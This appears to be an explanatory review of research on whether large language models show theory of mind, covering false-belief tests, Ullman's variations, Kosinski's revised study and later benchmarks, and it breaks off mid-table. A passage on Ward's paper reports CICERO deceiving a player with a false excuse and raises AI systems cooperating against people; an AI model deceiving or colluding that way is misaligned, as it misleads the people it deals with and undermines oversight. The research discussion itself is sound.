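# How robust is the evidence for theory of mind in large language models?

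## What does Ward's condition require, and why did Ward find the evidence inconclusive?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict their behavior. Someone who watches a woman search through her purse and thinks "she wants her phone and believes it's in there" is using it. The example comes from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which traces much of the modern research to a 1978 article by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Primatologists at first answered no and shelved the question. Child psychologists took it up and devised tests to find out at what age children have one. Researchers now give the same tests to language models, AI systems trained to predict text and usually then to follow instructions. Some models score well, but researchers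 disagree about how much a good score shows.

### The two classic tests

Much of the disagreement concerns the false-belief task, a test that asks what a character thinks or will do when the character's belief is false and the person tested knows it. In one of its two classic forms, the unexpected transfer task, someone moves an object while a character is away. For example, Jill puts a toy in a drawer and leaves the room, and someone moves the toy to a cupboard before she comes back. Asked where Jill will look, younger children consistently say the cupboard, because that is where the toy is. The correct answer is the drawer. Children all over the world go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years.

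The unexpected contents task uses a container whose label does not match what is inside. For example, a child looks into a crayon box and finds sweets. The tester then asks what another person, who has not looked inside, will think the box holds. The right answer is crayons. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Tomer Ullman (2023) says this is hard because the child has to keep in mind what is really in the box while reasoning about someone who does not know.

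The test works only if Jill's belief is false. If Jill had seen the toy go into the cupboard, a child who ignored what Jill believed and simply reported where the toy was would also answer correctly. But a false belief rules out only the shortcut of answering from reality. A test-taker could still pass by having learned that the answer in this kind of story is the first container. A four-year-old is unlikely to have learned this, but a system trained on a large share of the world's text is much more likely to have done so. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, make the similar point that people can succeed only by inhibiting their own belief about reality, whereas something simpler than belief tracking may explain a model's success.

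### What Ward asks of an AI person

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), Francis Rhys Ward applied these tests to the older philosophical question of when an AI system should be regarded as a person, in the sense that philosophers and courts sometimes extend to animals, corporations and states. Ward proposes agency, theory of mind and self-awareness as necessary conditions, and offers them to open a discussion rather than to settle the question.

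Ward's second condition has two parts. First, a system has theory of mind to the extent that it has "higher-order intentional ...", meaning mental states about mental states, such as a belief about what another agent believes. Second, an AI person should be able to use its theory of mind to interact and communicate with others through language.

Ward's first reason for the condition is that part of being a person is recognising and treating others as persons, which requires understanding that they are persons. The idea comes largely from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood*, which arranges six familiar themes about persons in order of dependence. The first three are that a person is rational, has mental states, and is the object of a certain attitude from others. The fourth, reciprocity, is the capacity to return that attitude. The fifth, verbal communication, depends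 on reciprocity, and the sixth, a special kind of self-consciousness, depends on verbal communication. Ward's second condition in effect combines reciprocity and verbal communication.

Dennett also worried about how to tell when something meets the fourth condition. In one of his cases, a dog wanted the chair its owner, Peter Ashley, was sitting in. The dog scratched at the front door, and when Ashley got up to let it out, it ran back and took the chair. It looks as though the dog intended Ashley to believe that it wanted to go out. Dennett then largely withdrew this interpretation, because the dog may only have learned that scratching brings Ashley to the door, which requires no thought about what Ashley believes. His rule was to ascribe the simplest, lowest-order states that explain the behaviour. Ward retells the story in a footnote as a case of deception but omits Dennett's second thoughts,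 which apply almost unchanged to language models. A model's right answer is good evidence that it has a belief about a belief only if a simpler explanation would have predicted a different answer.

The second reason comes from Paul Grice's theory of what it is to mean something by an utterance. Suppose a man tells his wife that he won't be home for supper. On Grice's account, he intends her to believe this, he intends her to recognise that intention, and he intends her to believe it because she recognises the intention. The second of these is a third-order intention, since he *intends* that she *recognise* that he *intends* something. Dennett contrasts this with leaving out the china that his daughter has broken so that his wife will see it. He intends her to form a belief, but the plan works whether or not she notices his intention, so he has not told her anything. If Grice is right, a system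 without higher-order states cannot communicate in the full sense.

Grice may be wrong, since few speakers are aware of having such elaborate intentions. Dennett replied that the intentions are unconscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes rival accounts that base meaning on the function of expressions or on social norms rather than speakers' intentions. On those accounts, inferring higher-order states from language use would require another argument. Ward grants that it may be premature to commit to any one theory of language use, but still requires an AI person to have enough theory of mind to cooperate and communicate, or to manipulate and deceive.

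That pairing is also why the answer matters to Ward, who studies how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. A system that can work out what people believe and want is better able to help and cooperate with them, but also to mislead them, since deceiving someone means intending that they believe something false. Ward calls the ability "dual-use" and gives the example of CICERO, an agent that Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy. CICERO excused its silence to another player by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. Several AI systems might also use the ability to cooperate with one another against people. Dennett described ordinary communication as "a sort of collaborative manipulation of audience by utterer", so the good and bad uses are hard to separate even in principle.

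### In what sense a model has beliefs

Many researchers doubt that a language model could have any mental states, let alone states about other people's. Ward gets round this with the intentional stance, Dennett's approach of describing a system by its beliefs and goals when doing so usefully predicts its behaviour. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained it through a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict the next move from the physics of the circuits, or from the program, but against a good machine neither is practicable. What works is to assume that the computer has the goal of winning and information about the board, and then to work out the most rational move. Whether it *really* has beliefs does not come into it. Ward likewise calls an AI system an agent in so far as it adjusts what it does as though it had beliefs and goals, and a footnote to the second condition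 refers the question of whether a system has intentional states at all back to this approach. (Other accounts of belief, which Ward mentions, look to a system's dispositions or its internal representations.)

The intentional stance makes the first part of the condition easy to meet, perhaps too easy. Dennett counted a potted ivy growing towards the light as a very low-grade intentional system. He also discussed a bird that feigns a broken wing to lure a predator from its nest. He held that, for anyone who adopts the stance without qualms, the bird is as much a second-order system as any human, even though its behaviour is rigid instinct.

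Ward's account of agency also has a stricter condition, which is that the system must pursue coherent goals and robustly adapt its behaviour to them across many different settings. Ward regards this as essentially equivalent to saying that mental descriptions of the system are useful, but the bird seems to pass one test and fail the other. If a model tracks a character's false belief under one wording of a story but loses it under a trivially different one, its score falls. Under Ward's robustness condition, this also weakens the case for describing the model as having beliefs about beliefs.

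### Counting the orders

Psychologists usually count these nested states from zero, while Dennett counts from one. The psychology paper *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* illustrates counting from zero with an example about a man called David and a newspaper.

| What David thinks | Psychologists' usual count | Dennett's count |
|---|---|---|
| There is a newspaper on the table | zero-order | first-order |
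| Jessica knows that there is a newspaper on the table | first-order | second-order |
| Jack believes that Jessica knows that there is a newspaper on the table | second-order | third-order |

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) count orders the way Dennett does, and by that count they describe most earlier work on language models as second-order.

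So a "first-order" false-belief question already calls for a belief about a belief. To work out that Jill will look in the drawer, a model has to believe, in the sense the stance allows, that Jill believes the toy is there. If the model reaches its answer this way, the answer is evidence for the first part of Ward's condition. But the question is one level below what Grice requires, because his third-order intention is second-order in the psychologists' numbering.

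Tests at that level exist, including one in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023). In its story, Sally and Anne are in a park with an ice-cream man by the fountain. Anne goes home for her wallet. The ice-cream man tells Sally that he is moving to the swings, and then, without Sally's knowledge, he meets Anne and tells her too. The question is where Sally thinks Anne has gone to buy ice cream, and the correct answer is the fountain. However, counting the layers in a question can mislead. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question about what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks may depend on a single event, if all four saw it and knew that the others had.

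### The evidence Ward cites

Ward relies on three studies of theory of mind in language models, by van Duijn and colleagues, Strachan and colleagues, and Ullman. Together they cover false beliefs, indirect requests, irony and faux pas, and all three used models from 2023 or earlier. Ward calls the results "somewhat mixed". According to the first two studies, the best models sometimes outperformed humans on some tasks, though the humans in van Duijn and colleagues' comparison were children aged seven to ten. But Ward adds, citing van Duijn and colleagues and Ullman, that performance appeared highly sensitive to prompting and to details of training. Ward also reports van Duijn and colleagues' hypothesis that training models to follow instructions raised their scores because it rewards "cooperative communication that takes into account interlocutor and context".

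Ward does not cite Michal Kosinski, who argued in 2023 that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. Ward addresses this claim only indirectly, through Ullman's paper, which criticizes it.

Despite the mixed results, Ward writes later in the paper that there is evidence that language models exhibit some degree of theory of mind. The word "inconclusive" refers to the larger question of whether any present AI system is a person, not to theory of mind alone. Each of the three conditions is necessary, so a confident answer would require evidence that a system meets all three or clearly fails one, and Ward has neither. Researchers dispute whether models have mental states, the theory-of-mind results are mixed, and Ward knew of no evaluations of self-reflection, which is one component of self-awareness. Even a system that met every condition might not be a person, since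 Ward thinks embodiment and identity may also matter.

More consistent scores would not have settled the second condition either, because that condition concerns cases in which someone is talking to the model. In nearly all the tests that Ward cites, the model reads about characters such as Sally or Sam and then answers questions about them. Strachan and colleagues open with the example of someone standing by a closed window whose friend remarks that it's a bit hot in here, as a polite way of asking for the window to be opened. Ward's condition would apply if the friend said this to the model, but a typical test item would put the remark in a story, addressed by one character to another, and have the model explain what the speaker wants.

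Concluding from such a score that a model meets Ward's condition requires two inferences. One is that the model reached its answers through states about the characters' beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the models that did well have theory of mind in the way that humans do. They note that decades of research have connected people's scores on these tests with real social abilities, and that this work has barely begun for language models.

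The other inference is that the model would form such states about the people it deals with, and act on them. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) gives grounds for caution here. It distinguishes "literal" theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, adapting one's own behaviour to them. When language models played simple matrix games with very simple partners, they could be good at predicting and quite poor at adapting, or the reverse.

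The second part of Ward's condition is that AI persons use *their theory of mind* to communicate. Ward grants that language models have a capacity for language "in some sense", but fluent conversation might not depend on theory of mind. In children, learning to talk is a key indicator of theory of mind. Ward doubts that the same inference holds for language models, and quotes Murray Shanahan's observation that humans learn language by interacting bodily with other speakers in a shared world, which a model does not do. Dennett, writing in the 1970s, denied that programmers communicate with computers in Fortran, because the program runs whether or not the machine recognises what anybody intends by it. Typing English to a language model may be different, but questions about Jill and her toy are a poor test of whether it is.

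Ward does not suggest a better way to measure theory of mind. The paper lists evaluating self-reflection among the open problems for self-awareness, but the only open problems it lists for theory of mind are cooperative AI and mitigating deception, which are both about steering the ability towards good uses.

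## Do models pass false-belief tests only in familiar forms?

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, posted the first of seven versions of a preprint, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Kosinski (2023) argued that models might have acquired theory of mind without anyone trying to build it. Human writing is full of people who believe different things, so a system that has to predict it would benefit from keeping track of who believes what.

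The classic tasks might have been in the models' training data, so research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 20 new unexpected contents tasks and 20 new unexpected transfer tasks. In one contents task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. In one transfer task, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away.

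The model had to complete three sentences about each story. One concerned the facts, such as what is in the bag. Another tested Sam's belief directly ("She believes that the bag is full of"). Kosinski worried that mentioning a belief might hint that it was false, so the third tested it indirectly, by stating that Sam was delighted to have found the bag and leaving the model to fill in what she loves eating. Each story had a reversed version, with label and contents swapped, and a model solved the task only if it got all six completions right. GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's most capable model, solved 90% of the tasks. GPT-4, which Kosinski added in a revision, solved 95%. OpenAI's models from before 2020 solved almost none.

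Kosinski also checked whether GPT-3.5 was merely reacting to which words occurred in a story. When he shuffled the words of the two stories above, the model gave the right set of answers 3% of the time for the popcorn story and 11% for the cat story, compared with 12.5% for guessing. So word counts do not explain the scores, but a slightly more complex shortcut might. A model that always answered belief questions with whatever the label said would have got full marks on every contents task.

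Some evidence suggested that models' success was not limited to familiar forms. When Kosinski fed GPT-3.5 the popcorn story one sentence at a time, the model gave "chocolate" a very low probability once Sam had opened the bag and looked. Likewise, the probability it gave to John looking in the basket fell from 80% to 10% if Mark moved the cat while John was watching. But Kosinski ran these checks on only two stories and did not count them toward a model's score.

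### Ullman's eight variations

Ullman took the same two stories and made four small changes, or perturbations, to each, to see whether the model would adjust its answer correctly. After most of these changes, the main character no longer has any reason to hold the false belief. Ullman tested GPT-3.5 on the changed stories using Kosinski's prompts. The percentages below are the probabilities that the model gave to the wrong word as the next word of the sentence, not failure rates over many trials.

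| Change to the story | Wrong answer | After "believes" or "thinks" | After the indirect prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | first container | 94% | 90% |
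| The cat is *on* the basket and then *on* the box, and John looks around the room | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him | basket | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% | 54% |

The last variation is probably the most damaging because it barely changes the story. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so he should look for it there. Ullman suspected that the model had learned a pattern from many similar stories, in which people look for things where they aren't, and such a pattern would produce this result.

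Other variations are weaker evidence. In one, Sam can neither read the label nor see inside the bag, so she has no reason to believe that it holds chocolate or popcorn. The sentence has no correct ending, although a 98% probability for "chocolate" is still far too confident. Ullman grants that the failure with "on" may come from poor understanding of the scene or of spatial relations, rather than of minds.

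In all eight variations, the wrong answer was more probable after the direct prompt than after the indirect one, which fits Kosinski's concern that the word "believes" is a hint. With the transparent bag, the model gave the right answer, "popcorn", a probability of 58% after the indirect prompt. Ullman at first reported a failure there too, but later corrected this. The earlier prompt had a double space before "Sam finds the bag", which made "chocolate" the more likely word. The correction removes one failure from Ullman's list, but it hardly strengthens the case for the model, since an extra space has no bearing on what Sam can see. It also shows the risk of relying on any result from a single prompt, including the others in the table.

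### Kosinski's stricter test

Kosinski then rebuilt the study, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each of the 40 tasks now had three true-belief controls, which change the false-belief story as little as possible to make the character's belief correct. In the contents tasks, the character opens the container and looks inside, or someone tells her what it holds, or the label is accurate. In the transfer tasks, she may watch the object being moved or hear about it. Each of the four stories has a reversed version, for a total of eight. Each story has two prompts, one about the facts and one about the belief, and a model must answer all 16 correctly to solve the task.

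This scoring gives no credit to a model that always answers belief questions with what the label says. Even if the model answers every factual question correctly, it passes only the false-belief story and the control with the accurate label. It fails the other two controls because the character in them knows the label is wrong. It gets 12 of the 16 prompts right but solves no contents task, whereas under the 2023 scoring it would have solved every one.

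Ullman was largely right about the model behind the original claim, which Kosinski now called GPT-3-davinci-003. Its score fell from 90% to 60% (24 tasks) after Kosinski corrected the stories on reviewers' advice, and then to 20% (eight tasks) under the stricter test, which also counted the controls.

GPT-4 held up much better, falling from 95% to 75%. In *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, Dolan (2025) reports that it solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks, and suggests that the transfer stories are harder because they have more places and actions to follow. That is probably not the main reason, since GPT-4 had solved every transfer task in the 2023 version. The controls are a likelier cause, although Kosinski had also corrected the stories and was testing a later release of GPT-4.

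### The comparison with six-year-olds

GPT-4's score of 75% and the scores of six-year-old children in past studies measure different things. Kosinski said the two matched, and the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats the comparison.

If a model has a probability *p* of getting any one prompt right, and its answers are independent, it solves a 16-prompt task with probability *p*¹⁶. A task score of 75% means *p* is about 98%, and a score of 20% means it is about 90%. Independence is a crude assumption, since a model that fails a control will probably fail its reversal too. The factual prompts are also easier than the others. If both models got all of those right, the same calculation over the eight belief prompts puts *p* at about 96% for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-3-davinci-003.

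Researchers scored the children far less strictly. Kosinski's benchmark comes from *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001), which combined 178 studies. As Kosinski points out, children in such studies typically had toys or pictures to help them, often only had to answer yes or no, and did not have to solve several variants of each task. If the answers were independent, a child who got each question right 75% of the time would solve only about 1% of Kosinski's tasks. Kosinski also cites research on errors that four- to six-year-olds make about *true* beliefs, so children might fail the controls too.

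On these stories, then, the comparison with children probably underrates GPT-4. It also depends heavily on the scoring. According to Ullman, the first preprint put GPT-3.5 level with nine-year-olds. A later 2023 version put the same model level with seven-year-olds, and Dolan equates the model's final score of 20% with three-year-olds. Kosinski had made the test stricter for the model but not for the children. He never gave his 16-prompt tasks to children, so nobody knows what age a score of 75% corresponds to.

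### How much should a failure count?

Ullman argues that a telling failure should outweigh a high average. If a machine correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but completely fails on 213 × 261, it would be silly to credit it with 99% success at multiplication. The failure suggests that it memorized the easy answers and never learned a general method. Ullman would also start by strongly presuming that a model lacks theory of mind, because people are so prone to see minds where there are none.

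Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight scenarios that the model failed. We cannot estimate how often a model fails from eight chosen failures, and Ullman mentions trying other cases but does not list them all. Kosinski added that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it does not understand transparency, in which case the failure is little evidence about its grasp of beliefs.

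Both arguments seem sound within their limits. Ullman's multiplication argument concerns what kind of process produces the answers, so it does not depend on how often models fail. But it works only if the hard question requires nothing beyond the disputed ability. Someone who knows how to multiply may still get 213 × 261 wrong without a pencil. Kosinski accepts much of Ullman's principle in his revised scoring, since a model that succeeds fifteen times within a task and fails once now gets no credit for that task.

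But his controls cover only part of Ullman's list. The control in which the character is told about the contents corresponds to the trusted friend, and the one in which the character is told about the move corresponds to Mark's phone call. The revised preprint has no control in which the character cannot read, wrote the label herself, or sees the cat sitting on top of a box, and none with a transparent container. The nearest is the story in which the character opens the container and looks inside. GPT-4's 75% therefore doesn't show whether it would have passed Ullman's best-known variation.

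### Why the transparent container causes trouble

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested Kosinski's explanation by spelling out the missing inference one step at a time. In a typical story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label, and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, so guessing would be right half the time. Pi and colleagues used 14 stories and ran each wording of each story 20 times, on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Kosinski's 75% also came from a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

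| Wording | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She looks at the container and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
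| She looks at the container and recognizes what it says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks at the container and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so the models' errors probably did not come from a gap in vocabulary, though this does not prove that they understood transparency. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, but both models still did worse than guessing. GPT-4 became reliable only when the story said that she recognized what was inside.

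The last two rows show that the improvement didn't come merely from adding text between the label and the question, or from mentioning Anna's mind. "Recognizes what it says" adds just as much text, and "visualizes" also refers to her mind, but neither helped nearly as much. The improvement probably didn't depend on the wording of particular stories either, since it appeared in 13 of the 14, and GPT-4 had little room to improve on the other.

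Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match patterns, because the successful wording was no closer to Kosinski's original stories than the unsuccessful ones. They also think that whatever theory of mind the models have is not robust. The second conclusion looks better supported. Working out that someone who looks at a transparent container will know what it holds takes some knowledge of physics, but it also requires inferring what a person knows from what she sees, which is a basic part of theory of mind. The successful wording nearly states that inference for the model. Kosinski was therefore right that the failure had a specific cause, but that cause is largely a weakness in the ability he was trying to measure.

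GPT-4 solved 90% of Kosinski's contents tasks, each of which included a story where the character opens the container and looks inside. It could connect looking with knowing in that form, but usually failed to when the container was transparent. However, Pi and colleagues note that people in the study by Strachan and colleagues also did fairly badly on a transparent-container version, so failing this item alone does not show that a model lacks something people have.

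### Spontaneous or trained?

Kosinski's conclusion became more cautious over time. The revised preprint considers John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. Searle concluded that a computer running a program does not understand language either. Kosinski replies that the man resembles a single neuron rather than a whole network. He thinks that if tiny rooms replaced every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain and worked the same way, the whole would still understand Chinese and have theory of mind. He concludes that the ability must appear somewhere between one room and a complete brain, but leaves it to the reader to decide whether current models have reached that point. The argument gives a reason not to dismiss models for being made of simple parts, but it does not help to interpret a score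 of 75%.

Pang, Pang and two colleagues responded to the published study in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, which appeared in the same journal in July 2025. They appeal to Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology much like the one Dennett applied to Ashley's dog. Because the scores rose so suddenly, they think developers probably trained or engineered the newer models explicitly to solve theory-of-mind tasks. If so, the ability did not emerge spontaneously, and the models should attribute false beliefs to characters in any story that resembles the test. They propose checking this with a transparent container.

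Ullman had already run a version of that check on GPT-3.5, and Pi and colleagues found the predicted error in GPT-4. But the error does not show that anyone trained the models for the test. Sally-and-Anne stories in ordinary training text could also produce it, and so could a weak grasp of the link between seeing and knowing. The scoring also partly explains the sudden rise. If prompts are assumed to be independent, the jump from 20% to 75% of tasks solved corresponds to a rise from about 90% to 98% of prompts answered correctly.

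Pang and colleagues leave open the possibility that models have theory of mind, and they ask for converging evidence from several kinds of test. Their more useful suggestion is to write tasks with "radically different patterns" rather than just changing the names and objects. Kosinski's assistants wrote 40 new stories, but each follows one of two plots that psychologists have used since the 1980s.

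## Do broader tests and newer models give steadier results?

By the time Pang and colleagues asked for several kinds of test, two of the studies Ward cites had already gone well beyond the two classic plots. In late spring 2023, van Duijn and colleagues compared 11 models with children at two schools in the Netherlands. The 37 children aged seven and eight took first- and second-order false-belief tests about Sally and Anne, as well as the Strange Stories, in which characters say things that are not literally true. In one, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets a pile of books and says she is really happy with them. The children had to say whether that was true and why she said it. Another 36, aged nine and ten, took the Imposing Memory test, which mixes true/false questions about nested mental states with questions about facts from the same stories.

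On the first two tests, a right answer earned one point and a good explanation up to two more, and the researchers converted the total to a score between 0 and 1. The children averaged 0.45 on the first-order test and 0.225 on the second-order one. Having to read the stories on a screen and type their explanations probably held them back, so their scores were not very hard to beat.

Most of the larger models did so on the first-order test, but only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly did on the second-order test. Even these two scored well below the children when the second-order question came in a completely new story. By contrast, rewriting the Strange Stories made almost no difference to the scores of the large models trained to follow instructions, and GPT-4's scores were close to perfect. GPT-4 was also the only model to do well on a previously unpublished version of the Imposing Memory test.

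### What instruction training added

Four of the 11 models were base models, which have learned only to predict text. None of these four reached the children's level overall, even though the researchers reworded the questions to suit them. The models that did reach it were all large and had instruction training.

Street and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM have the same size and initial training, but only Flan-PaLM had instruction training. On true/false statements about characters' mental states, PaLM got 59% right and Flan-PaLM 84%. But PaLM also got only 60% right on plain facts from the same stories, where guessing would give 50%. It called 73% of statements true when the question ended "true or false", and 47% when it ended "false or true". Because PaLM could barely take the test, its score is weak evidence about its grasp of minds. Much of what instruction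 training added may have been the ability to answer questions at all, which would be a more mundane explanation than van Duijn and colleagues' idea that this training rewards cooperative communication.

### Why the faux pas scores misled

Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in April 2023 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, that autumn, comparing them with a total of 1,907 people across all experiments. GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony, taking hints and explaining the Strange Stories, and people and all three models were near perfect on false beliefs. The exception was the faux pas test, where GPT-4 scored well below people, GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right, and LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, scored 100% in 14 of its 15 runs.

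In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round and says, "Oh, those curtains are horrible, I hope you're going to get some new ones." The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the answer scored as correct is no. The GPT models correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, but they usually replied to the key question by saying that the story did not make this clear. Only 2 of 349 responses stated that the speaker knew.

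The models might have failed to infer what Lisa knew, considered the right explanation without ranking it above the others, or identified the most likely explanation without committing to it. To distinguish between these possibilities, the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered this question correctly every time, which supports the third possibility.

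However, "didn't know" is the right answer to every story in this test, so a model that always assumes ignorance gets full marks. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions, in which the speaker's remark suggested ignorance, suggested knowledge or was neutral. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction each time, as did those of 900 new human participants. In 42 of 90 neutral cases, GPT-4 said it could not tell. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the neutral version from the one suggesting knowledge. It also reported in every story that somebody had said something they shouldn't have, even when nobody had. Its lead over people on the original test came largely from a bias that happened to produce the right answers.

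GPT-4's original answer also seems defensible, since the story never states what Lisa knew. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from making things up had made them overcautious, but they did not test this. Whatever the cause, the original test measured willingness to guess as well as ability to infer, and it ranked the models in nearly the wrong order.

### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

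Street and colleagues wrote seven short stories, with true/false statements that involve two to six mental states, using Dennett's way of counting. They tested Flan-PaLM in February 2023 and GPT-4 in January 2024. They also collected 29,259 responses from UK adults, each of whom judged one statement.

| Order | GPT-4 correct | Flan-PaLM correct | Adults' majority answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
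| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

The last column is based on the answer most adults gave to each statement. A majority answer is usually right more often than a typical individual's, so GPT-4's near-tie with the adults is more impressive than it looks. But the researchers used only 14 different statements at each order, each presented in four slightly different ways. The adults' lead at the fifth order was statistically significant, but GPT-4's lead at the sixth was not.

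GPT-4 also did better at the sixth order than at the fourth, and adults did better at the fifth than at the fourth. If depth of nesting were the main difficulty, scores should fall steadily. Street and colleagues found nothing odd about their fourth-order statements and speculate that people switch to a different mental process at the fifth order. With so few statements, a couple of unusually hard fourth-order ones seem at least as likely an explanation.

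### The 2023 tests on newer models

The closest thing to a rerun of the 2023 comparison with children appeared in January 2026, and two of the three researchers had worked on the original. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave the same tests to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and an unspecified version of Claude. All four are reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off.

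The models did so well on the old tests that there was little left to measure. Every model got full marks on first-order false beliefs, and all but Grok-3-mini did on second-order ones. GPT-5 also got full marks on the Strange Stories, and some of the other models' errors there were reasonable interpretations. In one story, a father walks into a kitchen where a pack of flour has exploded and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude and Grok-3-mini raised the possibility of sarcasm but concluded that he hadn't yet noticed the mess.

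These tests are well known, so the researchers also wrote eight new stories based on the principles behind Ullman's variations. They report scores for seven of the stories, each with two questions. A right answer with sound reasoning earned a full mark, and a near miss or a corrected answer earned half a mark.

| Model | Five other stories (out of 10) | Flower in a transparent bag, then an aquarium (out of 2) | Flower *on* a chest, then *on* a suitcase (out of 2) |
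|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Almost all of the models' failures are in two stories, and the wording of both is a problem. In the first, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it to an aquarium. Adu comes back and enters the room, and the story adds, "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." The questions are where Adu will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. The second story is the same except that Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase.

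De Haan and colleagues count the new location as the correct answer, because Adu would see the flower as soon as he looked. But neither story mentions him looking, whereas Ullman's version with the cat had John look around the room. The added sentence also strongly suggests that Adu still doesn't know the flower has moved, and someone who "will look for" a flower has presumably not seen it yet. At the moment he walks in, "the bag" seems a good answer. Nobody gave these stories to people, but when Strachan and colleagues gave 757 people a set of similar variations, people failed half of them. Four questions from two ambiguous stories are weak evidence that models still have a blind spot.

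The models did much better when the wording was clearer. One of the five other stories describes a see-through shoe box of toys labeled "nike shoes" and states that you can see what is inside. All four reasoning models said, or came close to saying, that Jake would believe the box held toys, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the same principle in 2023. The paper gives no scores for the eighth story, which repeats Ullman's most damaging change by asking where the person who moved the object will look.

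### Does reasoning add a new ability?

De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes models better at using an ability they already had. They cite a finding by Yue and colleagues that training models to reason mostly helps them reach answers the original model could already reach. In one example, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With reasoning off, Claude said Jake would believe the box held shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", Claude changed its answer to toys and explained correctly. Claude may have had the ability all along, but it may also have taken "Why?" as a sign of a mistake, since its second reply began by agreeing that the researchers were right to question the first.

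Comparing Claude with reasoning on and off supports a modest version of their view. Reasoning raised its score on the five clearer stories from 7 to 10, and on the Imposing Memory test from 92% to 100%. It made little difference on the Sally-Anne tests and the Strange Stories, where Claude did very well either way, so most of the improvement since 2023 on those tests must have another cause. Claude with reasoning off has still had the same training, so its scores cannot show what the original model could do. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest comparing reasoning models with their base models over many attempts at each question.

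### How an average can hide a bias

They also cite benchmark scores from Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, as evidence that reasoning helps. The scores date from February 2025 and cover somewhat older models. The benchmarks include ParaphrasedToMi, a large set of reworded Sally-Anne stories, in some of which the character's belief is true. BigToM has short stories about people's desires, beliefs and actions. FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss part of what is said. A model gets credit on FANToM only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly.

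| Model | ParaphrasedToMi, false belief | ParaphrasedToMi, true belief | ParaphrasedToMi, average | BigToM | FANToM, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% | 98.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 76.0% | 58.0% | 67.0% | 98.0% | 40.7% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
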